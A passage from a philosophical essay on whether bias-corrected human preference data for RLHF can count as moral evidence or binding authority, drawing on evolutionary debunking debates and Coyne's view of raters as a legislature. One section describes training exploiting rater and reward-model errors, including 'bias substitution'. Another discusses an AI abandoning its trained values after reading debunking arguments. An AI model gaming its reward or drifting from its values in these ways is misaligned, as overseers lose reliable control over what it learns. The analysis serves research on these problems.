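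In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) compares two principles about how far people must revise a belief in such cases. She accepts the principle that they must revise it to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. The stricter principle requires them to revise it to the extent that they lack good independent reason to think they are not mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief or on the arguments that led to it.

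She illustrates the difference with an experiment. You watch a short video, read some data on pet therapy for elderly patients, and become convinced that it works. The experimenters then tell you that the video contained subliminal messages for half the participants, which made them interpret the data in a particular way. There is a 50% chance that you were one of them, so you should be less confident. You can't restore your confidence by arguing that pet therapy works, that you believe it works, and that you must therefore have been in the half that saw no messages. The experimenters could conceivably have seen such a video too, but they have no evidence that they did, so they can keep their confidence.

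By Vavova's standard, the mere possibility of an unidentified bias is no reason to distrust the corrected signal. Past discoveries of rater biases are a better reason, because they make another bias more likely. How much confidence a developer should lose depends on how strong that evidence is and how large the remaining bias is likely to be.

The stricter principle would require her to show that raters are reliable about cases like the daughter's without using any of the judgements in doubt. If the doubt extends to human moral judgement in general, she can't do this. But Vavova argues in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* that this demand would also undermine almost everything else we believe. We can test our eyes against our ears, for example, but if we set aside all the senses at once, we have nothing to test them with. Vavova compares the stricter principle to treating beliefs as guilty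 until proven innocent.

So the stricter principle would leave the corrected signal without support, along with most of our beliefs about the world. The more modest principle lets a developer keep using the signal with somewhat less confidence, but it doesn't establish premise 3, which makes the positive claim that no serious distortion remains. Vavova writes in *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision* that showing we have no reason to think our moral beliefs are mistaken does not vindicate them.

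A developer who suspects an unidentified bias also can't tell which way to revise. When she discovers that raters like padding, she can lower the score of the padded answer. When she learns only that something is probably wrong, she can move the 62% preference for the short answer closer to 50%, but she has no reason to start preferring the long one. Vavova accepts that people sometimes have evidence of an error they cannot correct.

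In the later paper, Vavova argues that nobody can discover they are likely to be wrong about a subject without assuming something about it. The induction rests on the premise that padding and flattery misled raters, and anyone who knows this already knows something about what makes an answer good. The developer can use that knowledge to look for further errors. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, describes "gray cases", in which learning about an irrelevant influence is worrying but doesn't justify giving up the belief. He thinks it can still give a person reason to act on the worry. Here, the obvious action is to keep testing raters with pairs of answers that differ in only one respect.

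### The debunker's dilemma

Kumar and May (2019), in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*, give a reason to expect that the remaining biases are not too serious. To debunk a large class of moral beliefs, an argument must identify an influence that is both defective and a main basis for those beliefs. They argue that the known candidates tend to fail one of these tests. May restates this dilemma in *Defending Moral Judgment*, writing that an influence can be "either substantial or defective, but not both".

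The wording of moral problems and the order in which they are presented are clearly irrelevant to the right answers, but they usually have little effect on people's judgments. Kumar and May cite a meta-analysis in which about 80% of people's intuitions stayed the same, even leaving out studies that found no effect. Disgust from an unrelated source, such as a bad smell, makes people's moral verdicts slightly harsher at most. Evolution and automatic emotional reactions have a much larger influence, but it isn't clear that they are defective. For example, evolution gave us a concern for fairness and for other people's suffering, and most moral theories treat both as relevant.

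Length fits the dilemma fairly well. It strongly influences raters' choices, but part of that influence is legitimate because longer answers often contain more useful detail. A preference for padding alone is clearly a defect, but it presumably has less influence.

Flattery fits Kumar and May's dilemma less neatly. In HH-RLHF, raters chose the more validating answer little more than a third of the time, so validation can't have been the main reason for most choices. But when Chatbot Arena users made an invalid moral claim, the more validating answer led by 23 points. If validation caused most of that lead, its influence was both large and defective. Kumar and May could accept this, because their dilemma is about large and varied classes of belief. They expect debunking to succeed against narrow classes, and votes by people who have just been told they were right to mistreat someone are quite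 a narrow class.

If unidentified biases follow the same pattern, those that affect all kinds of comparisons are mostly small or partly legitimate, and the worst ones affect only particular kinds of question. That would support premise 3. But training can turn a small influence on raters into a large influence on a model. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a tiny share of pairs favouring bold type was enough to make a reward model prefer it in most comparisons. Kumar and May's evidence is about how much an influence changes people's own judgements, not how much a model trained on millions of those judgements will exaggerate it.

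A small influence can also decide a close comparison. A rater who finds two answers about equally good may pick the one with the friendlier opening. Friendliness is then the main reason for her choice, although it would never lead her to pick a terrible answer over a good one.

Kumar and May recommend selective arguments. Like Königs's, these target a pair of judgements that differ for a morally irrelevant reason. One of their examples is a study of judges who granted parole to about 65% of applicants after a meal and to almost none just before one. The study doesn't show whether the hungry judges were too harsh or the well-fed ones too lenient. Kumar and May also warn against relying on a single study.

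An argument of this kind has to name the difference that explains the judgements and describe it correctly. A preference for the short answer about the father might look like a bias towards brevity when it is really a preference for answers that get to the point. A critic who can't name any irrelevant difference can't use the argument, so unidentified biases can lower our confidence in the signal generally but can't debunk a particular verdict in this way. Kumar and May also reject the idea, which they associate with Rini, that moral beliefs count as debunked until somebody proves that their causes are sound. They think the debunker has to provide evidence of actual unreliability.

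### Unknown errors in other instruments

A defender of corrected data might say that this worry applies to every measurement. Any thermometer could have a fault nobody has thought of, but we still use thermometers.

We can, however, test a thermometer in melting ice. If it reads close to zero, its total error at that temperature is small, even if nobody has identified every cause. We can also compare it with thermometers that work on different physical principles. Scientists sometimes settle deeper questions in a similar way. In the early twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin's experiments gave precise measurements of the weights and sizes of atoms that agreed with one another, which helped persuade scientists who had doubted that atoms existed.

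Some preference data can be checked against an independent standard too. Hosking and colleagues checked answers themselves and found far more factual errors in assertive ones than crowdworkers had noticed. The comparison would have exposed this gap even if no one had suspected that an assertive tone was the cause. A developer can therefore bound raters' total error about facts without identifying every bias, but she has no such standard for the daughter's question.

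It would be unfair to demand a standard independent of all moral judgement, just as it would be unfair to demand a test of the senses that uses none of them. But a developer can check the choices of paid raters who spend three minutes on a comparison against those of people who have had a week to think, have talked to carers and have heard the arguments on both sides. If the choices match, haste probably did little harm. This test would still miss any bias that remains after a week of thought.

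### How large the remaining error would have to be

Small unidentified biases can't reverse a clear preference. Suppose that after correction, 70% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. In the Bradley–Terry formula, this is a lead of

log(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

on the log-odds scale, the scale on which the formula measures gaps between scores. The unidentified biases add an unknown error to this lead. Assume that the error has a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s. Assume also a flat prior, which means that before seeing the votes, we considered every possible true lead equally likely. The chance that B is really the better answer is then

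Φ(−0.85 / s)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If s is 0.3, the chance is about 0.2%. If s is 1.0, it is about 20%. The table gives the same calculation for other preferences.

| Corrected preference for A | Lead in log-odds | Chance that B is better, s = 0.3 | Chance that B is better, s = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 25% | 42% |
| 62% | 0.49 | 5% | 31% |
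| 70% | 0.85 | 0.2% | 20% |
| 90% | 2.20 | below 0.01% | 1.4% |

An error of 0.3 would turn an even split into 57% for one side, and an error of 1.0 would turn it into 73%. Headings, lists and bold type raised win rates on LMArena by 19 points. Going from an even split to 69% corresponds to an error of about 0.8, so one undiscovered bias of that strength would put us much closer to the last column than to the one before it.

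Many weaker biases do less damage if they are independent, because they partly cancel out. Nine independent biases with a standard deviation of 0.1 each have a combined standard deviation of only 0.3, and it would take a hundred to reach 1.0. But if all nine come from a single wish to feel reassured, they always push in the same direction and their combined standard deviation is 0.9. The chance that the 70% preference is wrong then rises from 0.2% to 17%.

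Collecting more votes doesn't reduce s if the new raters have the same tastes as the old ones. Ten thousand votes would only let a developer know very precisely that about 70% of raters prefer A. The flat prior also understates the doubt a little. If most pairs of answers are fairly close in quality, a large lead is more likely to be partly error. With a normal prior for the true lead, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, the 20% in the table becomes 27%.

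### Why optimisation makes the error matter more

These figures describe two answers that nobody selected for their scores. Developers usually test a correction on a fixed set of prompts and answers, called the audit distribution. They then train a language model to produce answers that score highly, and an answer can score highly because of a large error in its favour.

If quality and error are both normally distributed across answers, each with a standard deviation of 1, the best-scoring of 100 answers will on average score about 3.5 points above the mean, half from quality and half from error. Choosing that answer still improves quality, but by half as much as the developer will think.

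Rare, large errors are worse. Suppose one answer in a thousand contains something raters overvalue, perhaps a way of phrasing excuses that makes them feel forgiven, and it adds 6 points to the answer's score regardless of quality. On the audit distribution, the error in the gap between two random answers has a standard deviation of only about 0.27, which is below the 0.3 that looked safe in the table. An audit of 500 answers has a 61% chance of containing no such answer.

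Training changes this, even with the same raters and reward model. Under the e^(r/β) weighting from Shapira and colleagues' derivation, with β at 1, an extra 6 points makes an answer about 400 times as likely relative to an otherwise identical one, and the share of answers with the overvalued phrasing rises from 0.1% to 29%. With β at 0.5, it rises to 99%.

Correcting a known bias can make training more likely to exploit an unidentified one. If a developer penalises length, and raters also overvalue technical vocabulary because it looks thorough, the language model may write fewer words and more jargon. This is bias substitution: the pressure to score well shifts from the corrected feature to another irrelevant one, even though the audit would show that the length problem is gone.

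A developer can limit all this by choosing a larger β, though the model then learns less of what raters want. She can also show the trained model's answers to raters again. This would reveal the reward model's own mistakes, because the raters would dislike the answers it scored too highly, but it wouldn't reveal the raters' own bias, because they would approve of the excuses for the same reason as before. Even Wen and colleagues' trained readers accepted most of the wrong answers they saw after RLHF.

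### Agreement between raters with different backgrounds

The developer could ask different people. If an answer does well only with Chatbot Arena users, something about those users or that website may explain its success, but that explanation becomes less plausible if the answer also does well with nurses in Brazil and retired engineers in India. Disagreement between groups is useful too, because it shows where to look for a bias. For example, Chatbot Arena users strongly favor validation of invalid moral claims, while Community Alignment's raters lean slightly against it, so this taste is not universal.

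Agreement between groups is stronger evidence when the groups make their mistakes independently. Suppose each of several groups picks the better of two answers 70% of the time, independently of the others. When three groups agree, they are right 93% of the time. Now suppose a shared bias leads every group to the worse answer in one comparison out of ten, while the other nine are as before. The table shows how often the groups are right when they all agree.

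| Number of groups | Independent errors only | Shared bias in 10% of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93% | 71% |
| 5 | 99% | 60% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 20% |

When groups may share a bias, adding more groups makes a unanimous verdict less trustworthy. Ten groups that are each right 70% of the time will rarely all be right together, so if they all agree, a shared bias is the more likely explanation. Real groups may well be more accurate than this, but a developer can't find out how often they share a bias by counting how often they agree.

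Vavova makes a related point about people whom a dictator has brainwashed into agreeing with him. Their agreement is no evidence that he is right. Raters from different countries could still all like approval, confidence and fluent prose. They may also have the same screen layout, time limit and rate of pay, and they usually read answers by the same few language models. A developer who recruits in twenty countries but keeps all of this the same has tested for very little besides cultural biases.

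She would learn more from people whose likely biases oppose each other. Adult children who have told such lies have a motive to prefer the answer that excuses the daughter. People with early-stage dementia, who may soon hear such lies from their own families, have a motive to prefer the one that doesn't. If both groups prefer the short answer, self-interest can't explain both choices. The adult children's choice would be especially good evidence, because the short answer is less comfortable for them. Even so, both groups might have preferred it because they found it better written.

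## Whether preferences free of rater bias would be moral evidence

Suppose developers removed every bias in how raters compare answers, including those nobody has named. Raters would then choose between the two answers about the father based only on their views about lying, distress and the duties of daughters, unaffected by padding, praise, layout or haste. According to premise 4, the remaining preferences are the kind that can carry moral authority. In the evidence role, that means the raters' moral views tend to be right.

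The raters' choices would be good evidence of what they think. A developer who only wants to know whether most people would tell the father "soon" needn't consider where their opinions came from. But the origins matter if she treats those opinions as evidence about whether the lie is wrong, because evolution, upbringing and culture also shape them, and a length penalty isn't designed to correct for those influences.

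### An influence that every rater shares

A regression can measure the effect of length even if every rater likes long answers, because the answers differ in length. To measure the effect of something in the raters' own history, a developer needs raters who differ in that history. Suppose that raters give family loyalty a weight of w when they compare answers, and that

w = w₀ + k × e

where e is how strongly evolution attached a rater to her kin, k is the effect of that attachment on her judgement, and w₀ is the weight she would have given to loyalty without it. If e were 0 for some raters and 1 for others, and their weights were 0.4 and 1.0, the developer could work out that w₀ is 0.4 and k is 0.6. But if e is 1 for everybody, she sees only the 1.0. Perhaps the attachment explains all of it, or perhaps it explains nothing. More raters would only help her measure the 1.0 more precisely,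 and she can't hire any who didn't evolve.

She can do more about culture, since raters from societies with different customs of elder care do differ in the relevant way. But comparing them would show her only how much a custom changes people's verdicts, and she would still have to decide which society judges better.

Some shared views never appear as a difference between the answers that raters compare. Both answers are based on the assumption that the daughter owes her own father special care, so a rater's choice between them is not evidence of whether she does.

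Agreement among raters isn't much evidence by itself that a moral claim is true either. Kahane quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's point that if evolution would have given us all an attitude whether or not it was justified, our all having it is no reason to think it justified. Suppose a developer thinks a moral claim is as likely to be true as false, and that raters would have a 95% chance of accepting it if it were true. If they would be just as likely to accept it if it were false, their acceptance leaves her at 50%. If their chance of accepting it when false were 90%, her confidence should rise to 51%, and if it were 30%, to 76%. To treat their acceptance as evidence, she needs some reason to think that people's moral views depend on what is true.

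### Street's dilemma

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that moral realists can't supply such a reason. Realists believe that some evaluative truths hold independently of all our attitudes, including those we would have after reflection. If the lie to the father is wrong in this sense, it would still be wrong if every human being approved of it after careful thought. Her argument runs:

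1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on the content of our evaluative judgements.
2. Realists must say either that this influence had no relation to the independent truths or that it had one.
3. If it had no relation to them, most of our evaluative judgements are probably wrong.
4. If it had one, selection must have favoured ancestors who grasped the truths, which is a poor scientific explanation.

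Therefore realists can't give an acceptable account of how our values relate to the truth.

Street supports her claim about natural selection with judgements that people make in very different times and places. They think they have reason to survive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should repay help. Hardly anyone thinks they have reason to scream at an object because it is purple. Creatures with the common attitudes would have left more descendants, and chimpanzees seem to have simple versions of some of them. Street thinks selection shaped more basic inclinations, such as an animal's urge to feed its young, and that these then influenced our moral judgements. She doesn't claim that we inherit complete moral judgements, and she stresses that the evolutionary story is partly speculative.

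If we had evolved more like lions, she suggests, males would often have felt that killing another male's offspring was called for, and our considered moral judgements would have been different too. A developer could collect comparisons from such creatures and remove the effects of padding and flattery in the same way. The corrected reward model might predict their choices very well, but it would favour answers that excuse killing stepchildren, and the correction would give the developer no sign of this problem.

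Street argues that if evolution shaped our values without any relation to moral truth, the process was like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat might arrive, but only by luck, because the wind and tides don't depend on where the traveller wants to go.

Realists who claim a relation between evolution and moral truth have to explain why grasping moral truths would have helped anyone reproduce. A creature that fails to notice a fire may burn to death, but it is hard to say what would happen to one that failed to notice an independent moral truth. Street calls the realists' explanation the tracking account and compares it with what she calls the adaptive link account, on which ancestors who valued their children fed and protected them, so more of those children survived. This explanation doesn't depend on whether the attitude was true. The adaptive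 link account also covers attitudes that many people now reject, such as the tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of one's own group. The tracking account has trouble with these because it explains our attitudes by their truth.

Our ancestors benefited from knowing where boulders really were, which explains why we can trust our judgements about boulders. If Street is right, no such explanation exists for moral judgements as realists understand them.

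### Reflection with evolved values

One objection is that people don't simply follow their inclinations. They have been thinking about morality for thousands of years, and they can use that thinking to correct their inclinations. A developer could, for example, give raters a week to think about the father.

Street agrees that reflection has greatly changed what people value. But she argues that we can examine a value only by judging it against other values we hold fixed. If selection shaped all the values we started with, without regard to the truth, it also shaped the ones we use to judge the others. She compares this to sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools.

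Suppose a rater first accepts the lie because it comforts the father. During her week, she considers that he trusts his daughter and that people shouldn't betray those who trust them. She then wonders whether it's cruel to upset someone so helpless. Her view may end up more consistent, and the week has removed any effect of haste. But natural selection could plausibly have given us both our respect for trust and our concern for a helpless relative, in which case she has tested one evolved attitude against another.

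The reply works only if selection influenced nearly all of our values. Street describes them as saturated with evolutionary influence, which Kahane says could mean all, most or many of them. He thinks moral beliefs vary too much, across cultures and within them, for each to have a straightforward evolutionary explanation. If only some do, and we can roughly tell how strong the influence was, we should lower our confidence in proportion. He allows that Street could complete her argument by showing that culture and reflection did nothing to improve the values selection started us with, but he doesn't think she has shown this yet.

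### Realist answers and third factors

Realists can also dispute that evolution fully explains moral beliefs. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* argues that if people came to some moral beliefs by recognising good reasons, a purely scientific explanation of those beliefs is incomplete, as it would be for competent mathematical beliefs. This is a fair objection to simply assuming that the evolutionary explanation is complete, but it doesn't show that people do recognise such reasons, and a developer needs to know whether her raters do.

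Perhaps moral insight is a by-product of some other ability. Selection presumably didn't favour talent at astrophysics, yet some people have it. Street answers that astrophysics grew out of simpler abilities that selection did favour, those for understanding our physical surroundings. Moral insight would similarly have to grow out of a simpler ability to grasp moral truths, and the realist would have to explain how that ability arose. She thinks that ability, like the human eye, would be too specialised to have arisen by accident.

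Some realists identify moral facts with natural facts that our ancestors could have detected. If badness just is suffering, for instance, it is easy to explain why they noticed it. Street replies that we can work out which natural facts are the moral ones only by relying on our existing moral judgements, which face the same problem. A developer who decides to measure goodness by the father's distress has already made such a judgement.

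Third-factor accounts accept that selection did not track moral truth, but hold that some further fact explains both why we hold a belief and why it is true. *Evolution and Impartiality* (Kahane 2014) describes Knut Skarsaune's version. Evolution disposed us to think that pain is bad because creatures that avoided injury left more offspring. If pain is bad, evolution led us to a true belief, even though the belief's truth played no part in the process. In David Enoch's version, survival is good, so selection pushed us roughly towards the truth when it pushed us towards valuing whatever helps us survive. Erik Wielenberg argues that the mental capacities that lead us to believe we have rights also give us those rights.

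Each version assumes a moral claim to defend moral beliefs, which can look circular. Defenders reply, much as Vavova does, that a ban on such assumptions would undermine perception and mathematics too. This is a good answer to a sceptic who wants us to give up all our moral beliefs at once, but it is less useful to a developer who wants to learn from raters. She can assume that the father's distress is bad and conclude that raters who dislike it are right, but she already believed it was bad before she hired them. To show in the same way that they are right about how much distress justifies a lie, she would have to assume an answer to the question she is asking them.

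She might instead argue that if raters are right in easy cases, such as that torture and betrayal are wrong, perhaps they are also right about the daughter. Their success in easy cases gives their verdict some weight, but it is limited evidence about a hard one. Easy cases are often easy because our inclinations all point the same way, while the daughter's case is hard because kindness and honesty conflict.

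### Debunking partiality to support impartial benevolence

The closest philosophical precedent for vindication by removal is *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (de Lazari-Radek and Singer, 2012). It starts from a problem that troubled the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who found two principles equally credible although they often conflict. According to rational egoism, a person has reason to promote only her own good. According to universal benevolence, one person's good matters no more, from the point of view of the universe, than anyone else's.

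De Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that evolution explains why we favour ourselves and our relatives, and that this undermines our justification for doing so. They don't think it explains belief in universal benevolence. In an article with the same title as theirs, *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, Crisp (2025) summarises how they think we came to grasp that principle. On their account, the ability to reason helped our ancestors survive, and creatures that have it can also grasp necessary truths that don't help them survive. They support this by pointing to thinkers in Judaism, Christianity, Confucianism, Buddhism and Hinduism who reached similar principles.

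The argument for corrected preference data has a similar form, with length and flattery in place of partiality and the remaining preferences in place of universal benevolence. But de Lazari-Radek and Singer give a separate reason to believe in universal benevolence, which is that we can see its truth by reasoning. A length penalty or a separate reward head provides no such reason to accept the raters' remaining preferences.

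Their argument also protects an abstract principle, whereas raters give verdicts on particular answers. Crisp, who shares their trust in rational intuition, contrasts it with "parochial evidence from the morality of our time". The choices of a few hundred raters hired this year look very much like parochial evidence, so someone who accepted the argument would have little reason to consult the raters.

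The psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene makes a related case against some intuitions behind deontology, the view that certain acts can be wrong even when they lead to the best outcome. Many people who would refuse to push a man off a footbridge to save five others would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five. As Kahane reports, Greene suggests that our ancestors faced hand-to-hand violence for long enough to evolve a strong aversion to it, while indirect ways of killing are too recent to arouse the same reaction. Singer adds that it makes no moral difference how long a method of killing has existed.

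A critic could make a similar argument against raters who prefer the short answer about the father. People may dislike lies because liars were dangerous in the small groups in which humans evolved. If that discredits the dislike, only the father's comfort seems to matter, and answering "soon" is fine. But evolution plausibly explains our concern for his comfort too. Kahane raises this problem for Greene's remarks about charity. Greene thinks we neglect distant children because of an accident of evolution, and Kahane replies that the same accident explains why we care about nearby ones. We could respond by caring about all children equally or by caring about none.

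Kahane's earlier objection to Singer was that reasoning can't rescue a discredited concern for kin by extending it to everybody. He illustrates it with a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard. If that is pointless, counting all the grass in the world is pointless too.

### Kahane's objections

In his reply to de Lazari-Radek and Singer, Kahane grants their claims about what evolution can explain. His main objection is that universal benevolence requires us to count everyone's good equally but does not specify what anyone's good is. To apply it, we need other beliefs, such as the belief that suffering is bad, and few beliefs have a more obvious evolutionary explanation. If such an explanation discredits partiality, it also discredits these beliefs, and without them the principle does not support any particular action.

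One could defend the belief that suffering is bad against debunking by saying that reason independently confirms it, by offering a third-factor account, or by giving up realism. Kahane argues that a defender of partiality can use the same three defences. For instance, many people would say that their special duty to their own children also survives rational reflection. He adds that a tendency to put oneself first has no effect on behaviour until it is combined with some idea of what is good for oneself. If selection favoured that tendency, it must also have favoured beliefs about pain and pleasure, so it's difficult to debunk one and keep the other.

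Crisp argues that the filter lets too much through. Evolution should favour people who care about themselves and their kin, so it explains pure egoism no better than pure impartiality. If escaping an evolutionary explanation were enough, egoism would pass too. He thinks even defenders of special concern for kin can answer the evolutionary challenge, because they can also claim that their principle is self-evident.

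Crisp has nevertheless moved towards de Lazari-Radek and Singer's view since 2012, and his reasons show what positive support could look like. If two acts differ only in that one produces more happiness, he can't see how it could be rational to choose the other. He is less sure that he has reason to favour himself when two outcomes differ only in whether he or another innocent person does better. He has also come to doubt that there is a lasting self whose interests could have the importance that egoists give them. These reasons are open to dispute, but they support the principle itself and don't depend on debunking its rivals.

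Kahane states that a theory gains no additional justification from not being debunked. He imagines followers of a cult who disagree about why their leader is great, then discover that they admire him only because someone brainwashed them. They have no reason left to think him great in any way, so they can't resume their disagreement just because all their views are equally suspect.

A developer could go further and remove every evolved attitude from her data. Kahane expects that little we recognise would survive. The views of a good life that are hardest to explain by evolution include ascetic contemplation of philosophical truths and celibate communion with God. The remaining data might show no concern for whether the father is frightened. No sensible developer would want that, so she has to keep some evolved attitudes and reject others, such as favouritism towards one's own group. She may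 well choose correctly, but she would have to defend her choice with moral arguments. She can't rely on the corrected signal to choose, because it contains both kinds of attitude.

### Debunking arguments as filters on an AI's values

Dale and Saad discuss how developers might use debunking arguments when they choose values for AI. The simplest use is to remove values that a successful argument has discredited. An argument can also lower developers' confidence in their present views enough that they have to consider views they had dismissed, or it can change how much weight each value gets. It may also affect whose preferences count. For example, developers might exclude some people's preferences if those preferences turned out to depend thoroughly on debunked beliefs about insiders and outsiders.

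Such a filter helps only if people keep other values they can use to revise their views. For example, an argument against favouring their own group would still leave them with fairness. Global arguments leave no such values. Dale and Saad consider these the clearest threat but arguably the least plausible, because rejecting an argument can be more reasonable than overhauling most of one's beliefs. Where correction is impossible, they suggest relying on values the argument doesn't reach, using the AI only where the discredited values are irrelevant, or finding a principle for acting under moral uncertainty that hasn't been debunked.

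The size of the suspected error also matters. If our moral concepts are only slightly parochial, an AI with our values might still act tolerably well. If we are badly wrong about something as important as animals' moral status, giving an AI our values could lead to a moral catastrophe, though not obviously a worse one than we already cause by acting on those values ourselves.

Dale and Saad also consider how an AI trained to share human values might abandon some of those values if it read a debunking argument after release. It might learn to reject prejudice against outsiders because the prejudice comes from tribal instincts, then use the same reasoning to reject the importance of friends and family.

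Dale and Saad doubt that ordinary RLHF would prevent this. RLHF works well when people can easily judge what they couldn't easily do. In one early experiment, a simulated agent learned to do a backflip from about a thousand bits of human feedback, because anyone can tell which of two attempts looks more like a backflip. Judging a response to a debunking argument is much harder. Dale and Saad think it would be foolhardy to let a high-stakes decision depend on how an untrained adult would respond to such an argument, even though most adults have had feedback from other people all their lives. An AI that had learned only from raters' choices about everyday requests would be no better prepared.

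Developers could collect feedback on an AI's responses to debunking arguments, but experts disagree about the right responses, so it's unclear whose feedback to use. It's also unclear how anyone would check the AI's responses to new arguments. Dale and Saad think it is safer for an AI to change its values too little than too much, because people can later correct a system that was too cautious. So they prefer to train it to ask a human overseer before any high-stakes action. The overseer would also have evolved values, and would need better grounds for a decision than agreement among most raters.

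## Whether raters' preferences can bind without being evidence

Parents settle their baby's name by choosing it, without having to detect a correct one. Raters' preferences might likewise count because of whose they are, even if Street is right that nobody can explain how raters would detect independent moral truths. In Coyne's authority role, a developer treats the raters' choice between the two answers about the father roughly this way. Premise 4 could be defended on this reading in two ways. Moral truth might depend on people's attitudes, or a fair procedure might settle what an AI system should do without settling what is morally true.

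### Constructivism

Constructivists think that moral truths follow from attitudes people already have, or from what people would agree to under suitable conditions. Street's dilemma doesn't threaten this view, because if our values make moral claims true, it is no coincidence that we often get those claims right. On this view, her lion-like creatures, who approve of killing stepchildren, might be right by the only standard that applies to them.

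But a constructivist has to say whose attitudes count. If each person's own values determine what she ought to do, the daughter's values settle whether she may say "soon", not the values of a few hundred strangers. If the attitudes of a whole society or of all humanity count, the raters are a sample, and their choices are evidence of what the larger group's attitudes imply. Constructivism makes moral facts easier to find than realism does, because developers can ask people what they value, but it doesn't let the raters settle those facts by choosing.

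Most constructivists also wouldn't treat a hasty choice as binding. A rater may believe that people shouldn't deceive those who trust them and still pick an answer that excuses such a lie. Her attitudes conflict, and someone has to work out which she would keep after the kind of reflection Rawls described. Constructivists therefore still face the problem of correcting preferences.

### Coyne's conditions for authority

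People who lose a fair vote often have reason to accept the result even though they think it is wrong. Coyne has this kind of authority in mind when he compares raters to a "mini-legislature", whose decisions always give developers a reason to train their models to follow them.

His two conditions are that the raters be selected to be representative, perhaps by lot, and that the designers consent. He supports selection by lot by citing philosophers who would choose political representatives that way. He admits that most of us would recoil from giving one randomly chosen person much power over us, but thinks a representative group is easier to accept. Designers seldom consent explicitly, but they may show their consent in how they set up the raters' role and word the instructions.

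One objection is that raters who answer to a company can't have authority over it. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies that then supervise those same governments. A company could similarly choose the topics and the method of counting votes, then not interfere with the results.

Developers who wanted raters' preferences to bind as legislators' votes do would have to change much of their usual practice. They couldn't test raters against reference labels or treat low agreement as a fault, since legislators who disagree aren't making errors. They would also have to tell raters what they were deciding. Coyne suggests asking, for example, whether the system should be able to produce an answer at all. The HH-RLHF crowdworkers instead chose the more helpful reply in their own conversations with a model. A person could enjoy praise in her own conversations and still vote against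 a system that praises everyone, so the reply she chooses may not show how she would vote.

Coyne would give raters' preferences authority on questions where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the answer. On factual questions, he thinks developers should consult people with relevant knowledge, and on style they may largely follow their own taste. Whether to lie to someone with dementia may be a question for raters, but the praise in the long answer is partly a matter of style. Asking raters to choose between the two answers mixes these questions together, and Coyne recommends collecting judgements on them separately.

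Even if representative raters chose the long answer and the company owed it to them to train the model on that choice, the daughter might still wrong her father by lying.

### Who the raters are

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rate answers for its 2022 InstructGPT paper. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (González Barman, Lohse and de Regt, 2024) reproduces a voluntary survey of them, which 18 or 19 people seem to have answered, judging by the percentages. The largest national groups were Filipinos and Bangladeshis, at 22% each, followed by Americans at 17%. About three quarters of respondents were under 35, nobody was 65 or older, and nearly 90% had a university degree. OpenAI had also screened the contractors for agreement with its researchers, so this pool met neither of Coyne's conditions.

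Leaving a group out of the rater pool can change which answer wins. Suppose people over 65 make up 20% of the public, and 80% of them prefer the short answer about the father, perhaps because they can imagine being him. Among everyone else, 45% prefer it. Then 52% of the public prefers the short answer, but only 45% of a pool with no one over 65 does. Hiring more raters of the same ages wouldn't help, and neither would weighting by age, because the pool has no older raters whose answers could be given more weight.

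Ordinary users' ratings come from many more people. González Barman and colleagues report that by January 2024, people in 193 countries could rate ChatGPT's answers. But these users probably tend to be young and well educated, some models are available only to paying users, and some people are more inclined than others to give feedback. OpenAI hasn't agreed to be bound by these ratings either. It withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o even though the users who tried it before launch had seemed to like it.

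Researchers recruited raters more carefully for datasets such as PRISM and Community Alignment. Coyne says few suitably representative or diverse datasets exist, because annotation is expensive and depends heavily on crowdworkers. Even a perfectly representative dataset would meet only one of his conditions, and a company that trains on it could still discard whatever it dislikes.

It is also unclear whom raters should represent. González Barman and colleagues think that a panel representative of the whole world is hardly possible, so developers have to choose a population and decide which differences within it matter. Developers make these choices before the raters have any authority, and different choices could produce a different majority.

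Their own argument for pluralism is partly that people in different social positions notice different errors. Their example is primatology, where researchers overlooked the active role of female primates until more women entered the field. This is a good reason to recruit widely, but it mostly supports using raters' preferences as evidence. A developer looking for overlooked harms might recruit people with early dementia well beyond their share of the population. If the raters were voting, she would need a separate argument for giving this group that much influence.

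Coyne notes that majority rule has a stronger claim on the losers when people vote on many issues and everyone has a chance to win some of them. But a minority of raters who put honesty first might lose every comparison of this kind. If developers then treat their votes as noise, the finished reward may not reflect their preferences at all.

González Barman and colleagues also ask whether a pluralistic process should admit sexist or racist views. They would exclude such values from the instructions to raters. They suggest the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a moral boundary because many countries already accept it, at least in law. Constitutions limit legislatures similarly. Such a limit is easier to reconcile with the raters' authority if developers announce it before anyone votes.

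### Correction as overruling

The hypothetical correction at the start of this discussion changed a 73% preference for the long answer into a 62% preference for the short one. That may be an improvement if the raters' preferences are evidence of which answer is better, but if they are binding, like votes in a legislature, the developer has reversed the result of the vote.

If an election official deducted votes from a tall candidate because height has nothing to do with governing, the official would be right about height but would still be falsifying the election. A developer who deducts points from responses for length or warmth does much the same. Voters are entitled to choose for poor reasons, so an unwise preference doesn't justify the deduction.

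Officials can, however, improve the conditions of a vote without changing the count, for example by varying the order of names on the ballot so that no candidate always comes first. Developers can similarly vary which answer appears on the left, give raters more time, and point out false claims before raters choose. If a padded answer then loses, it is because raters voted against it.

The raters could also decide for themselves what to correct. Coyne describes Collective Constitutional AI, in which a representative outside body chooses the principles and a language model applies them. If such a body voted to penalise flattery, a developer who did so would be carrying out its decision. But the developer couldn't tell from a general vote against flattery how large a penalty the voters wanted, and the size can change which answer wins. In the invented example, subtracting 0.5 points instead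 of 1.5 would leave the long answer in the lead.

### The case for laundering preferences

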